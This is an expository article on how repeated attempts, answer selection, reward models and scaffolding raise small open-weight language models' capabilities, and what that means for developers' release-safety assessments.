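# How inference compute and scaffolding raise the capability of small open-weight AI models

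## Small open-weight models and what users can add to them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best known are language models, which produce text by continuing the text they are given. People use them to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Some open-weight models have trillions of parameters and run only in data centers, while others are small enough to run on a home computer. After a small model is published, users can let it work longer on a problem, run it many times, or build software around it. Each of these can raise the share of tasks it completes. The size of those gains matters to anyone deciding whether a model is safe to publish, because nobody can recall the parameters afterwards.

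### Weights, tokens and inference

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it responds to any input. It processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

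Training sets a model's weights. The developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until its predictions improve. Inference is the use of the finished model. The developer pays for training before release, but the user of an open-weight model decides how much inference to run. By a common rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use. A model that uses N parameters and makes k attempts at a task, each T tokens long, therefore needs roughly 2 × N × T × k operations. The developer fixes N, and the user chooses T and k.

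The qualification "in use" matters because some models use only part of their parameters to produce each token. A dense model uses all of them. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, and Stan (2026) explains in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that only part of such a model runs for each request. The parameters are divided into many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. The name of Qwen4-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives both counts: 35 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active. Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B*, puts the active figure at 3.8 billion and reports that each token passes through 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. Producing a token therefore takes roughly a tenth of the computation that a dense model of 35 billion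 parameters would need. The model still needs enough memory for all the experts, because the next token may use different ones.

The total parameter count also depends on what is included. Alibaba's Qwen team's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 57 billion parameters for the same model, compared with the "35B" in its name. Most of the difference is a lookup table for short sequences of text, which has about 20.5 billion parameters by Faisal's count and is excluded from the 35B figure.

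### What counts as small

Here, a small model is one that runs on a single consumer graphics card, which in practice means up to roughly 40 billion parameters after compression. The research organization Epoch AI calculated this limit from the card's memory in an analysis with data to August 2025. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of the usual 16, so a parameter takes about 0.54 bytes. The card must also hold a cache of the text so far, which Epoch AI puts at 6.6 gibibytes (GiB) for about 8,000 tokens, and about 2 GiB for the running software. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has about 22.4 GiB of memory. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 13.6 GiB for its weights, which brings the total to 22.2 GiB and nearly fills the card. The same calculation gives a limit of about 40 billion parameters for the newer RTX 5090, which sold for under $2,500. Epoch AI estimates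 that models of this class trailed the best models of any size by 6 to 12 months.

The ceiling on model size depends on how the model is run. Long reasoning lowers it because a longer text needs a larger cache. Epoch AI puts the cache for a 20,000-token output at 15 GiB, which by the same arithmetic leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters on an RTX 5090. Moving part of the model off the card raises the ceiling. *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from Unsloth, which makes tools for running models locally, lists Alibaba's model at 20.5 to 24.7 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits, provided the lookup table stays on an ordinary solid-state drive. At 8 bits the weights take 40.5 gigabytes, too much for either card. So the model counts as small despite its 57 billion listed parameters, but only in compressed form.

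Enthusiasts have pushed this much further. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes how Axel Labs ran a 748-billion-parameter open-weight model on one RTX 4090 by using a large amount of main memory. Epoch AI warns that such offloading tends to make a model much slower. That model is clearly not small, so the working definition requires the weights to fit on the card itself, not counting tables that the software can read from disk.

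Research papers use "small" much more loosely. Some papers use it for models with one billion parameters, others for models with more than 100 billion, and a few for cheap closed models. At 4 bits, the weights alone of a 100-billion-parameter model take about 54 gigabytes, while an RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. A sound finding about a "small" model of that size may therefore have little bearing on what a person can do at home.

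### Open small models and closed flagships

Several large developers publish small models and sell access to their strongest one. Alibaba is the clearest recent example. On November 16, 2026, it launched the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max and kept the weights closed, which Stan notes it had not done with earlier Qwen flagships. It said at the time that small and medium-sized Qwen4 models would follow as open releases, according to *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out 18 days later under a license that lets anyone modify it and use it commercially.

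Epoch AI's tables show the same pairing in other companies' 2025 releases. OpenAI published gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model of about 22 billion parameters, in the same week of August as the closed GPT-5. Google released the open Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, within two weeks of the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro. Not every company follows this practice, and the Chinese company DeepSeek openly released the 748-billion-parameter model that Axel Labs squeezed onto one card.

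Commercial interest probably explains much of this, since a company that gives away its best model has less to sell. But the pattern also rests on a safety assumption that developers seldom state, that a small model is too weak to do much harm. DeepSeek has come close to stating it. On December 3, 2026, it published a summary of its risk policy. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy requires one approval for offering a model as an online service and a separate one for releasing its weights. The company compares each candidate with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones.

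*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes the resulting tiers. A model that is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model in a given area of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, falls in the lowest tier, and DeepSeek may publish it once it passes the applicable safety assessments. A model that matches or beats the strongest open one also needs further analysis and an ethics committee's approval. One that reaches the frontier needs a documented margin of safety as well. The tiers are based on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available, and depend on a model's ability rather than its size. Still, a model that fits on a graphics card will usually fall in the lowest tier. It is unclear how firmly DeepSeek stands by the document, since *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026) reported the next day that it had disappeared from the company's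 website.

However, according to 刘, the same policy holds that systemic risk depends not only on a model's abilities but also on its behavioral tendencies, the resources it can call on and the setting in which it runs. DeepSeek also says that it tests models intended for open release without the guardrails of its online service, because those guardrails are not included with the weights. Such testing does not by itself include the extra computing power or software that a downloader might add.

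### Three things users can add

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a model after its initial training and sorts them into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for further training. Many of the techniques require no further training, and those that do typically use less than 1% of the computation of the original run. Far more people can afford this than can afford to train a leading model.

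Three additions that leave the weights unchanged matter most for small models: more attempts, longer reasoning, and a scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop to act in. Suppose a shopkeeper's script adds up each month's sales from a spreadsheet but always misses the last day. If the shopkeeper asks a small model once for a correction, the answer may well be wrong. With more attempts, the shopkeeper can ask twenty times, get somewhat different corrections, and keep one whose January total matches the till. With longer reasoning, the model works through the problem in writing before it answers. It traces a sale made at 3 p.m. on January 31, finds that the script stops counting at the midnight when that day begins, and checks its correction against February. With a scaffold, the model no longer has to rely on the shopkeeper's description.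 The software opens the script for it, runs each proposed correction on the real spreadsheet, and returns the new total to the model as text. It repeats this until the total is right or the budget runs out.

People combine these methods freely, and each pass through the scaffold's loop is another attempt. Developers now build some of these methods into the models. Users of Qwen4-35B-A3B can set its reasoning effort to one of four levels or switch reasoning off, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, for example on the shopkeeper's own scripts, and combine the altered model with all the methods above.

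### What a benchmark score measures

Most of the evidence on these methods consists of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is the share correct or a similar figure. The evaluator writes the instructions for each task, limits how long the model may reason, and decides which tools it gets and how many attempts count. Each of these choices can change the score even when the weights stay the same, so a score reflects both the model and the test procedure.

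Careful reports state how a benchmark score was obtained. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Qwen4-35B-A3B 25 points on its general index, and 智东西 specifies that this was at the highest reasoning setting. In Epoch AI's tables, OpenAI's closed model o1-mini, whose size is undisclosed, scored 60% at its ordinary setting and 62% at its high one on a test of graduate-level science questions. Other gaps between settings are much larger. Epoch AI also found that developers' own results tend to be slightly higher than those of outside testers. It adds that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so their scores may overstate their ability.

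These problems also affect comparisons between models. On a coding benchmark called DeepSWE v1.1, the closed Qwen4-Max scores 75.7 in Alibaba's charts, as Stan reports them, and the open Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 61.8 according to Unsloth. On those figures, a model that fits on a home graphics card gets about four-fifths of the score of a flagship nearly 70 times its nominal size. The less alike the two test procedures were, the less reliable this comparison is. On Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks at a computer's command line, the same two models score 48.5 and 21.2, but the first score comes from version 4.0 of the test and the second from version 4.1, so the apparently much wider gap means very little.

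### The claim and its open questions

The claim examined here is that the risk of releasing a small open-weight model depends on the computing power, tools and modifications its users can add, as well as on its weights. If so, a developer who tests only the bare model may judge a release safe when it is not.

Whether that is right turns on several questions, most of them empirical:

- How fast does the chance of at least one success grow with the number of attempts, and can a user who does not know the answer tell which attempt is the good one?
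- How much do longer reasoning and a scaffold do for a model that is weak to begin with? Davidson and colleagues observed that enhancements often start to work only once a model is large enough.
- How do the gains compare with those from training a bigger model, and do they survive on tasks of many dependent steps, where an early mistake spoils what follows?
- At what point does running a small model over and over cost more than using a large one?
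- What does a small open model contribute for someone who can also pay for access to a closed frontier model?
- How can a developer who has to decide today allow for improvements that users will make next year?

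## Repeated attempts and the chance that one succeeds

The simplest way to raise a small model's capability is to let it attempt a task more than once. This requires only a loop, and a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. Researchers measure the benefit as coverage, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Papers on programming usually call this pass@k.

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Coverage on a benchmark is the average of this last probability over all its tasks, each with its own p.

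Suppose that a large model solves a task 60% of the time in one attempt, and that a small model's attempt costs a thirtieth as much. If the small model's p is 0.05, it needs 18 attempts to reach 60%, because 0.95^18 is just under 0.4. Those attempts cost 60% as much as the large model's one attempt. When p is low, the number of attempts needed is roughly proportional to 1/p, so at p = 0.001 the small model needs about 916 attempts, which cost about 30 times as much as the large model's one. The costs are equal near p = 0.03. At these prices, the small model can be worth using even if it succeeds only one-twentieth as often per attempt, as long as something can recognize the successful attempt.

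### Tasks that no number of attempts will solve

If a model has no chance of solving a task (p = 0), then 1 − (1 − p)^k is zero for any number of attempts k. A model that can solve only half the tasks in a benchmark will therefore never cover more than half, however many attempts it makes. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, in general, coverage rises towards one minus the share of tasks that the model never solves.

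They also prove that putting a model's average success rate into the formula overstates coverage whenever tasks differ in difficulty. For example, if a model has no chance of solving half the tasks and a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of the others, its average success rate is 2.5%. For 100 attempts, the formula then gives a coverage of 92%, while true coverage is just under 50%.

It is harder to say whether p is ever exactly zero. A model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually produce the right one, but a p of one in a billion is zero for practical purposes. Testing cannot distinguish a p that small from zero. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) reanalyzed published records of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, on 140 programming-contest problems. The model had failed all 10,000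 attempts on 87 of them. That record rules out a p much above 0.0003 for any one of those problems, but a user with a million attempts might still solve some of them.

The ceiling also depends on more than the model's weights. Like a benchmark score, p depends on the whole test procedure, as Singh and Singh stress, so a different prompt or length limit can raise p for a task above zero or reduce it to zero.

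### Ten thousand attempts per problem

The best-known measurements come from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem from open-weight models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The problems were school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F) and programming contests (CodeContests). For SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, they used a much larger open-weight model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, and stopped at 250 attempts per problem. Each of these attempts was a complete session in which the model used software tools to browse and edit the code.

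| Open-weight model | Parameters | Benchmark | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| Gemma-2B | 2 billion | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | 70 million to 12 billion | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 236 billion | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time combined two closed models and scored 43%. Given enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is small enough for a home graphics card, beat a single attempt by the closed GPT-4o on all four other benchmarks. The Pythia row is an example of the ceiling. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia did poorly because its training data contained too little code.

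They also compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the 70-billion-parameter version at equal amounts of computation. On both mathematics sets and on the formal proofs, the smaller model always solved a larger share of problems in at least one attempt. On CodeContests the larger model was almost always the better choice, presumably because the smaller model's success rates were too low for extra attempts to make up the difference. These results fall on either side of the break-even point illustrated by the worked example.

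The models are old, and the percentages matter less than the shape of the curves. Within a model family, coverage rose at a similar rate with the logarithm of the number of attempts, and the curves differed mainly in where they started. A small model and a large one from the same family had to multiply their attempts by roughly the same factor to raise coverage from one given level to another.

### Why the average follows a power law

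For one task, the probability that every attempt fails falls exponentially, because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. At p = 0.05, about 14 more attempts always halve it. Coverage, the share of a benchmark's tasks solved by at least one attempt, rises much more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that coverage after k attempts often follows exp(−a·k^−b), where a and b are constants fitted to the model and benchmark. When coverage is high, the share of unsolved tasks is close to a·k^−b, a power law, so halving that share means multiplying the number of attempts by 2^(1/b). If b is 0.3, each halving takes about ten times as many attempts as the one before.

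Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the Pythia models' failure rate on each of 128 MATH problems fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate across problems still follows a power law because a small number of problems have extremely low success rates.

After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the tasks whose success rate per attempt, p, is well above 1/k, and almost certainly not those whose p is well below it. The share still unsolved is roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. If the share of tasks with success rates below p shrinks like p^b as p approaches zero, the unsolved share shrinks like k^−b. Schaeffer and colleagues proved this and, under mild conditions, its converse. In the simplest case, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average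 of (1 − p)^k is exactly 1/(k + 1), so b is 1. Without a tail of very hard tasks, the unsolved share falls faster than any power law.

So b describes a model paired with a benchmark, and Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers help produce it by choosing problems with a wide spread of difficulty. For a single task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, at a rate set by that task's p. If p is 0.01, at least one of a few hundred attempts will very probably succeed.

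A user with a long queue of tasks does have to deal with the tail of hard ones. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) show how to use the pass@k curve to predict how many distinct tasks will be solved within a total budget. If the user retries each task until it is solved and b is below 1, as is common, the number solved grows only as the budget to the power b, because a few hard tasks take up most of the attempts. They prove that the best order is to try every unsolved task once, drop the ones that were solved, and repeat. The user doesn't need to know in advance which tasks are hard.

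### Predicting coverage from a few attempts

Running 10,000 attempts on every task takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to forecast coverage at large k from fewer attempts. They usually plot coverage at small k on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain that this method is unreliable because the early part of the curve may not yet follow the power law, and because all the points come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated. Some of the extended lines rise above 100% coverage. The team instead fits a two-parameter beta distribution to the tasks' success rates and uses most of the test attempts on the tasks with the fewest successes, since those determine coverage at large k. On MATH and CodeContests, these forecasts were closer than those of the older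 methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts.

Singh and Singh prove that n attempts per task determine coverage up to n attempts but, in general, no further, so no such method can recover the rest from the data alone, even if the benchmark has infinitely many tasks. For a task with p = 0.01, the model has an 85% chance of failing all 16 attempts. For a task with p = 0.00001, it will almost always fail all 16, so 16 attempts barely distinguish the two tasks. Over 1,000 attempts, the model will almost certainly solve the first but has only a 1% chance of solving the second.

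The resulting uncertainty can be very large. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, results from 16 attempts per problem are compatible with a failure rate at 1,000 attempts anywhere from 0.09% to 17%. The rate from the long records is 6.7%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the top of the range was over 2,600 times the bottom. With 64 attempts per problem, the range for the 8-billion-parameter model narrowed to 6.6% to 6.8%. These ranges understate the uncertainty because the calculation leaves out the noise from using a benchmark with only 128 problems.

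A fitted distribution gives a single forecast, but that forecast depends on the assumed shape of the tail. When Singh and Singh fitted the beta distribution to the 70-billion-parameter model's results on GSM8K, it predicted a failure rate of 0.001% at 1,000 attempts, whereas the rate estimated from the recorded attempts was about 0.2%. Nearly all of the difference came from one problem out of 127, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. It solved every other problem more than a fifth of the time. On MATH, the same method predicted too many failures. Safety testers often care most about rare successes, so a forecast from a few attempts per task should not reassure them much.

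Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, predict coverage from a model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and the number of attempts. They find that when the compute for training and use is fixed, it is best to train a smaller model on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter and sample it more often. Developers already train small models well past that ratio to reduce the cost of running them, which also makes the models well suited to repeated attempts. The evidence comes from 106 research models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on eight simple tasks, so applying the finding to models forty times larger is an extrapolation.

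### Attempts that depend on each other

All of this assumes independent attempts. *UpSkill* (2026) warns that identical prompts can yield strongly correlated attempts, especially when sampling is nearly deterministic, and suggests discounting k to an "effective number of attempts". Bay and Yearick tested for such dependence by running Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters, on 500 MATH problems in five separate sessions of 256 attempts per problem. Across the benchmark, the correlation between any two attempts at the same problem was 0.40, but nearly all of it arose because some problems are easier than others. For a fixed problem, the remaining correlation was about 0.0007.

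The formula therefore works well for a single task with fixed settings. When a model keeps giving the same answer, p is close to 0 or 1. A model that always picks the most likely token produces the same text every time, so a thousand attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. More randomness or differently worded prompts may then help, because they change p.

Attempts can also be designed to build on each other. An independent attempt has to find every step of a solution. If a problem needs five steps and the model finds each with probability 0.3, a complete solution takes about 410 attempts on average. If the model could recognize each correct step and start the next attempt from there, it would need about 17. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts*, approximate this by having the model write notes on the useful results and dead ends in each batch of attempts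 and read them before the next batch. They tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter open-weight model, on problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament. An ordinary attempt was correct 54.0% of the time, and the most common answer among 128 attempts was correct 61.8% of the time. After three rounds of notes, the average attempt was correct 73.5% of the time. The formula for independent attempts does not cover such methods, so a forecast based on it can underestimate what a user can achieve with them.

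### Coverage and usable accuracy

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. Usable accuracy is the share of tasks on which the submitted answer is correct. The two are close when a proof checker or a good test suite can check every attempt, though test suites can be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code, which lets some attempts pass by luck. Their results changed little when they removed those problems.

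On the mathematics sets, coverage depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess counts. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers on GSM8K and found sound reasoning behind more than 90% of them. They did not check Pythia-160M's reasoning. Guessing probably explains part of its 57% coverage on MATH, since 10,000 attempts allow many guesses.

Without an automatic check, the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answer can be wide. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. They tried three automatic ways of choosing an answer, and the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Bay and Yearick found a similar gap for the 1-billion-parameter Llama after 256 attempts, when coverage was 88% but submitting the most common answer gave an accuracy of 45%. In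 *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) forecast the highest score that a separate scoring model will give to any of N attempts, but the highest-scoring attempt may still be wrong.

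## Choosing the right answer among many

A user who runs a model a hundred times still has to submit one answer. The chance that it is correct is coverage multiplied by the chance of selecting a correct attempt when there is one. Selection can get worse as coverage rises, which is why accuracy barely moved in Brown and colleagues' MATH results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Among problems with at least one correct attempt, selection succeeded on about 49% with 100 attempts per problem, but only 42% with 10,000.

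### Voting

The selection method that takes the least compute is majority voting, or self-consistency, which submits the most common final answer. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote among 100 attempts is almost always right. If the correct answer still comes up 30% of the time but one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, a vote among 100 attempts is right only about a tenth of the time, and a vote among 1,000 almost never. As the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of voting therefore approaches the share of tasks for which the model's most common answer is correct.

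More elaborate sampling does not necessarily change that limit. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an entry in a contest with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The entry used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, far too large for a home graphics card. Plain voting solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with scores from 34 to 42. Varying the prompts, adjusting the randomness and mixing strategies brought no improvement. The top entry scored at least 46.

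Voting also requires answers that software can compare. This is easy for numbers, but two correct programs may have hardly a line in common.

### Tests that let wrong answers through

For programs and formal proofs, the user can check each attempt and submit the first one that passes. A proof checker rejects every wrong proof, but a test suite covers only some of a program's possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass.

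Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct and f the chance that a wrong attempt passes the tests, and assume that every correct attempt passes. The share of passing attempts that are correct is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

If 5% of a model's attempts are correct (p = 0.05), and the tests pass every correct attempt and 2% of wrong ones (f = 0.02), the chance that an accepted answer is correct is 0.05 / 0.069, or 72%. With p = 0.01 and the same tests, it is 34%, so about two in three accepted answers are wrong. More sampling makes it more likely that some attempt passes, but it does not raise either figure, because the passing attempts come from the same mixture of right and wrong ones. Only a better model or stricter tests can raise them. To raise 34% to 95%, the tests would have to pass only about one wrong attempt in 1,900, instead of one in 50.

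In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this effect on short programming exercises. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each of a range of open and closed models and accepted those that passed the original tests of the HumanEval benchmark. When they ran the accepted programs through a much larger set of tests, weaker models' programs failed more often. For many of the weaker models, even accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by the closed GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could close the gap. Results on a second benchmark, MBPP, were similar.

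The formula accounts for at least part of this. A weak model writes more wrong programs for each correct one, so a larger share of its passing programs are wrong even if its wrong programs pass only as often as a strong model's. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weak models also write more fragile code. In one task, a program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One solution also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

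Extra attempts can make results across a whole benchmark worse. Easy tasks yield a passing program within a few tries, so programs accepted later come mostly from hard tasks, where p is low and passing is weaker evidence that a program is correct. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, even though they treated computation as free. At high enough penalties, the best limit was zero.

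The result depends on poor tests, and most of it came from a minority of tasks whose tests were especially poor. A user with a proof checker doesn't face this limit. But most real software has worse tests than a benchmark does, and a small model that writes its own tests may repeat the misunderstanding that made its program wrong.

### Scoring attempts with another model

Many tasks have no test to run, but a second model, called a reward model, can score each attempt instead. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main types by what they score. An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete solution. Developers train it on solutions labeled right or wrong, or on pairs in which one solution is better. A process reward model scores every step, so it can show where a solution went wrong, but its training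 data cost more. Either people mark each step, or software restarts the solving model from each step many times and records how often it reaches the right answer.

The usual way to use these scores is best-of-N, which makes N attempts and submits the one with the highest score. With a process reward model, the user must first combine each attempt's step scores into one, for instance by taking the last, the lowest or the average. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all attempts that reach the same answer and submits the answer with the largest total.

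A reward model can, in principle, pick out a correct answer that appears only once in a hundred attempts, which voting would discard. But best-of-N can also select a wrong answer that the reward model overrates, and such answers are more likely to appear as N grows. Liu and colleagues report that reward models often become unreliable on subjects, difficulty levels or solution styles unlike those in their training data. A high score on the standard tests for reward models does not guarantee good selection.

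### Searching step by step

A process reward model can also guide a solution while the solving model is still writing it. In beam search with a budget of 16, the solving model writes 16 possible first steps. The reward model scores them, the software keeps the four with the highest scores, and the solving model writes four possible next steps for each, for a total of 16 again. The cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. If the scores are accurate, this directs the budget to the most promising partial solutions.

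Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of these methods in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They used PaLM 2-S*, a closed Google model of undisclosed size, on 500 competition problems from MATH. They first tried a reward model trained on a public set of human step labels, but its weaknesses were easy to exploit even with best-of-N, probably because a different model had written the labeled solutions. They then trained a reward model on PaLM's own attempts.

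Beam search clearly beat best-of-N when the budget was small, but it often fell behind as the budget approached 256 attempts. Lookahead search, which writes a few steps further before scoring each candidate, generally did worst for the same amount of compute. Snell and colleagues think the stronger searches were exploiting errors in the reward model. Some of the solutions these searches found ended in repetitive filler, and others were only one or two steps long. On easy problems, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew. It helped on moderately hard problems, but no method helped much on the hardest fifth.

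Snell and colleagues nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the attempts by choosing the method to suit each problem's difficulty. That count excludes the 2,048 attempts per problem they used to judge difficulty.

They also compared the model with one about 14 times larger, giving both the same total compute for training and use. The smaller model did better on easy and medium problems when use was light, and the larger one did better on hard problems or when use was heavy. This comparison favors the small model under light use because the training compute it saves goes to extra attempts. If the model processes 0.16 tokens in use for every training token, it gets about 258 times its normal inference compute. At 22 tokens, it gets about 16 times. Someone who downloads open weights doesn't train either model, so an equal-compute comparison gives the small model only 14 times. That is close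 to the heavy-use case, in which extra attempts were worthwhile only on the easier problems.

### Letting the model judge itself

A user without a trained reward model can ask a language model whether a solution is correct. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) tests this approach by having open-weight reasoning models, including one with 14 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, find the first wrong step in solutions to hard mathematics problems. Changing a few words of the instructions could move the score by 3 to 4 points. The models sometimes gave verdicts in the wrong format or solved the problem themselves instead of checking the given solution. A small amount of further training on examples of good checking fixed most of these issues.

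In their survey, Liu and colleagues find that a model's skill at judging answers is closely related to its skill at solving problems, especially in mathematics and programming. A small model is therefore likely to be a poor judge on the problems where it most needs one. Asking a model to correct its own work has a similar weakness. Snell and colleagues trained a version of PaLM to revise its answers, but it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. They had to use voting or a reward model to select the best answer from the whole series of revisions.

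### A 1-billion-parameter model against one with 405 billion

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested how much a good verifier can improve a very small model. They paired open-weight models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters with seven process reward models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion. For each solving model, they looked for the best strategy among best-of-N, beam search and a variant of beam search that explores several separate trees. Most runs used up to 256 attempts. They used problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME24, a set of 30 harder ones.

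| Solving model | Parameters | Method | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1 billion | Verifier, 512 attempts | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3 billion | Verifier | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 405 billion | One attempt | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | Verifier | 95.2% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | One attempt | 97.3% | 79.8% |

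All five models have open weights. The smallest model beat the largest Llama on MATH-500 by four problems out of 500, but on AIME24 it solved only three problems to the largest Llama's seven. The 3-billion-parameter model beat the largest Llama on both tests, though by only two problems on AIME24.

Even the smallest reward model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was larger than the 1-billion-parameter model it guided. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues report the effects of voting and reward model size separately. On MATH-500, the model scored 76.8% in one attempt, 83.6% with voting, 88.0% with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and 91.0% with a 72-billion-parameter one. At 4 bits, the largest reward model's weights take about 39 gigabytes, more than an RTX 5090 can hold. The team also used a 32-billion-parameter model to extract the 1-billion-parameter model's final answers, because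 some of its outputs did not mark them properly.

The verifier's compute may also cancel the small model's efficiency advantage. Liu and colleagues calculate that the 3-billion-parameter model used 28% less inference compute than the 405-billion-parameter model. Their table lists only the solving models and gives no figure for verifiers. If their calculation excludes verifiers, adding a 7-billion-parameter verifier that reads every token once would raise the small model's total to about 2.4 times the large model's.

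The large models in the comparison had one attempt and no verifier. They would probably also have gained from several attempts and a verifier, since these raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 83.8% to 91.8% on MATH-500. With the same help, the Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters all scored between 90.6% and 91.8%, so a tenfold difference in size barely affected scores on this benchmark. Either the verifiers limited the scores or the benchmark had too few hard problems left to separate the models.

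Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did worse when it searched with any one of three of the seven verifiers than it would have with plain voting. One of the three guided its search for the smallest multiple of 30 written with only the digits 0 and 2. The search ended at 660, a wrong answer that the verifier scored 0.81. With another verifier, the same model reached the correct answer, 2220, which also received 0.81.

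### Gold at the programming olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for school students with six hard programming problems worth 100 points each. The official tests are a reliable verifier, but contestants can use them to score at most 50 programs per problem.

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b. The problems divide into 39 subtasks, and the model wrote 5,000 candidate programs for each. It also wrote programs to generate test inputs and others to check that the inputs were valid. The software ran every candidate on 100 of these inputs and grouped those with identical outputs. It then entered the candidate with the longest written reasoning from each group in a tournament, where the same model compared two candidates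 at a time, with ten comparisons per group. The software submitted programs from the groups with the most wins, up to the limit of 50.

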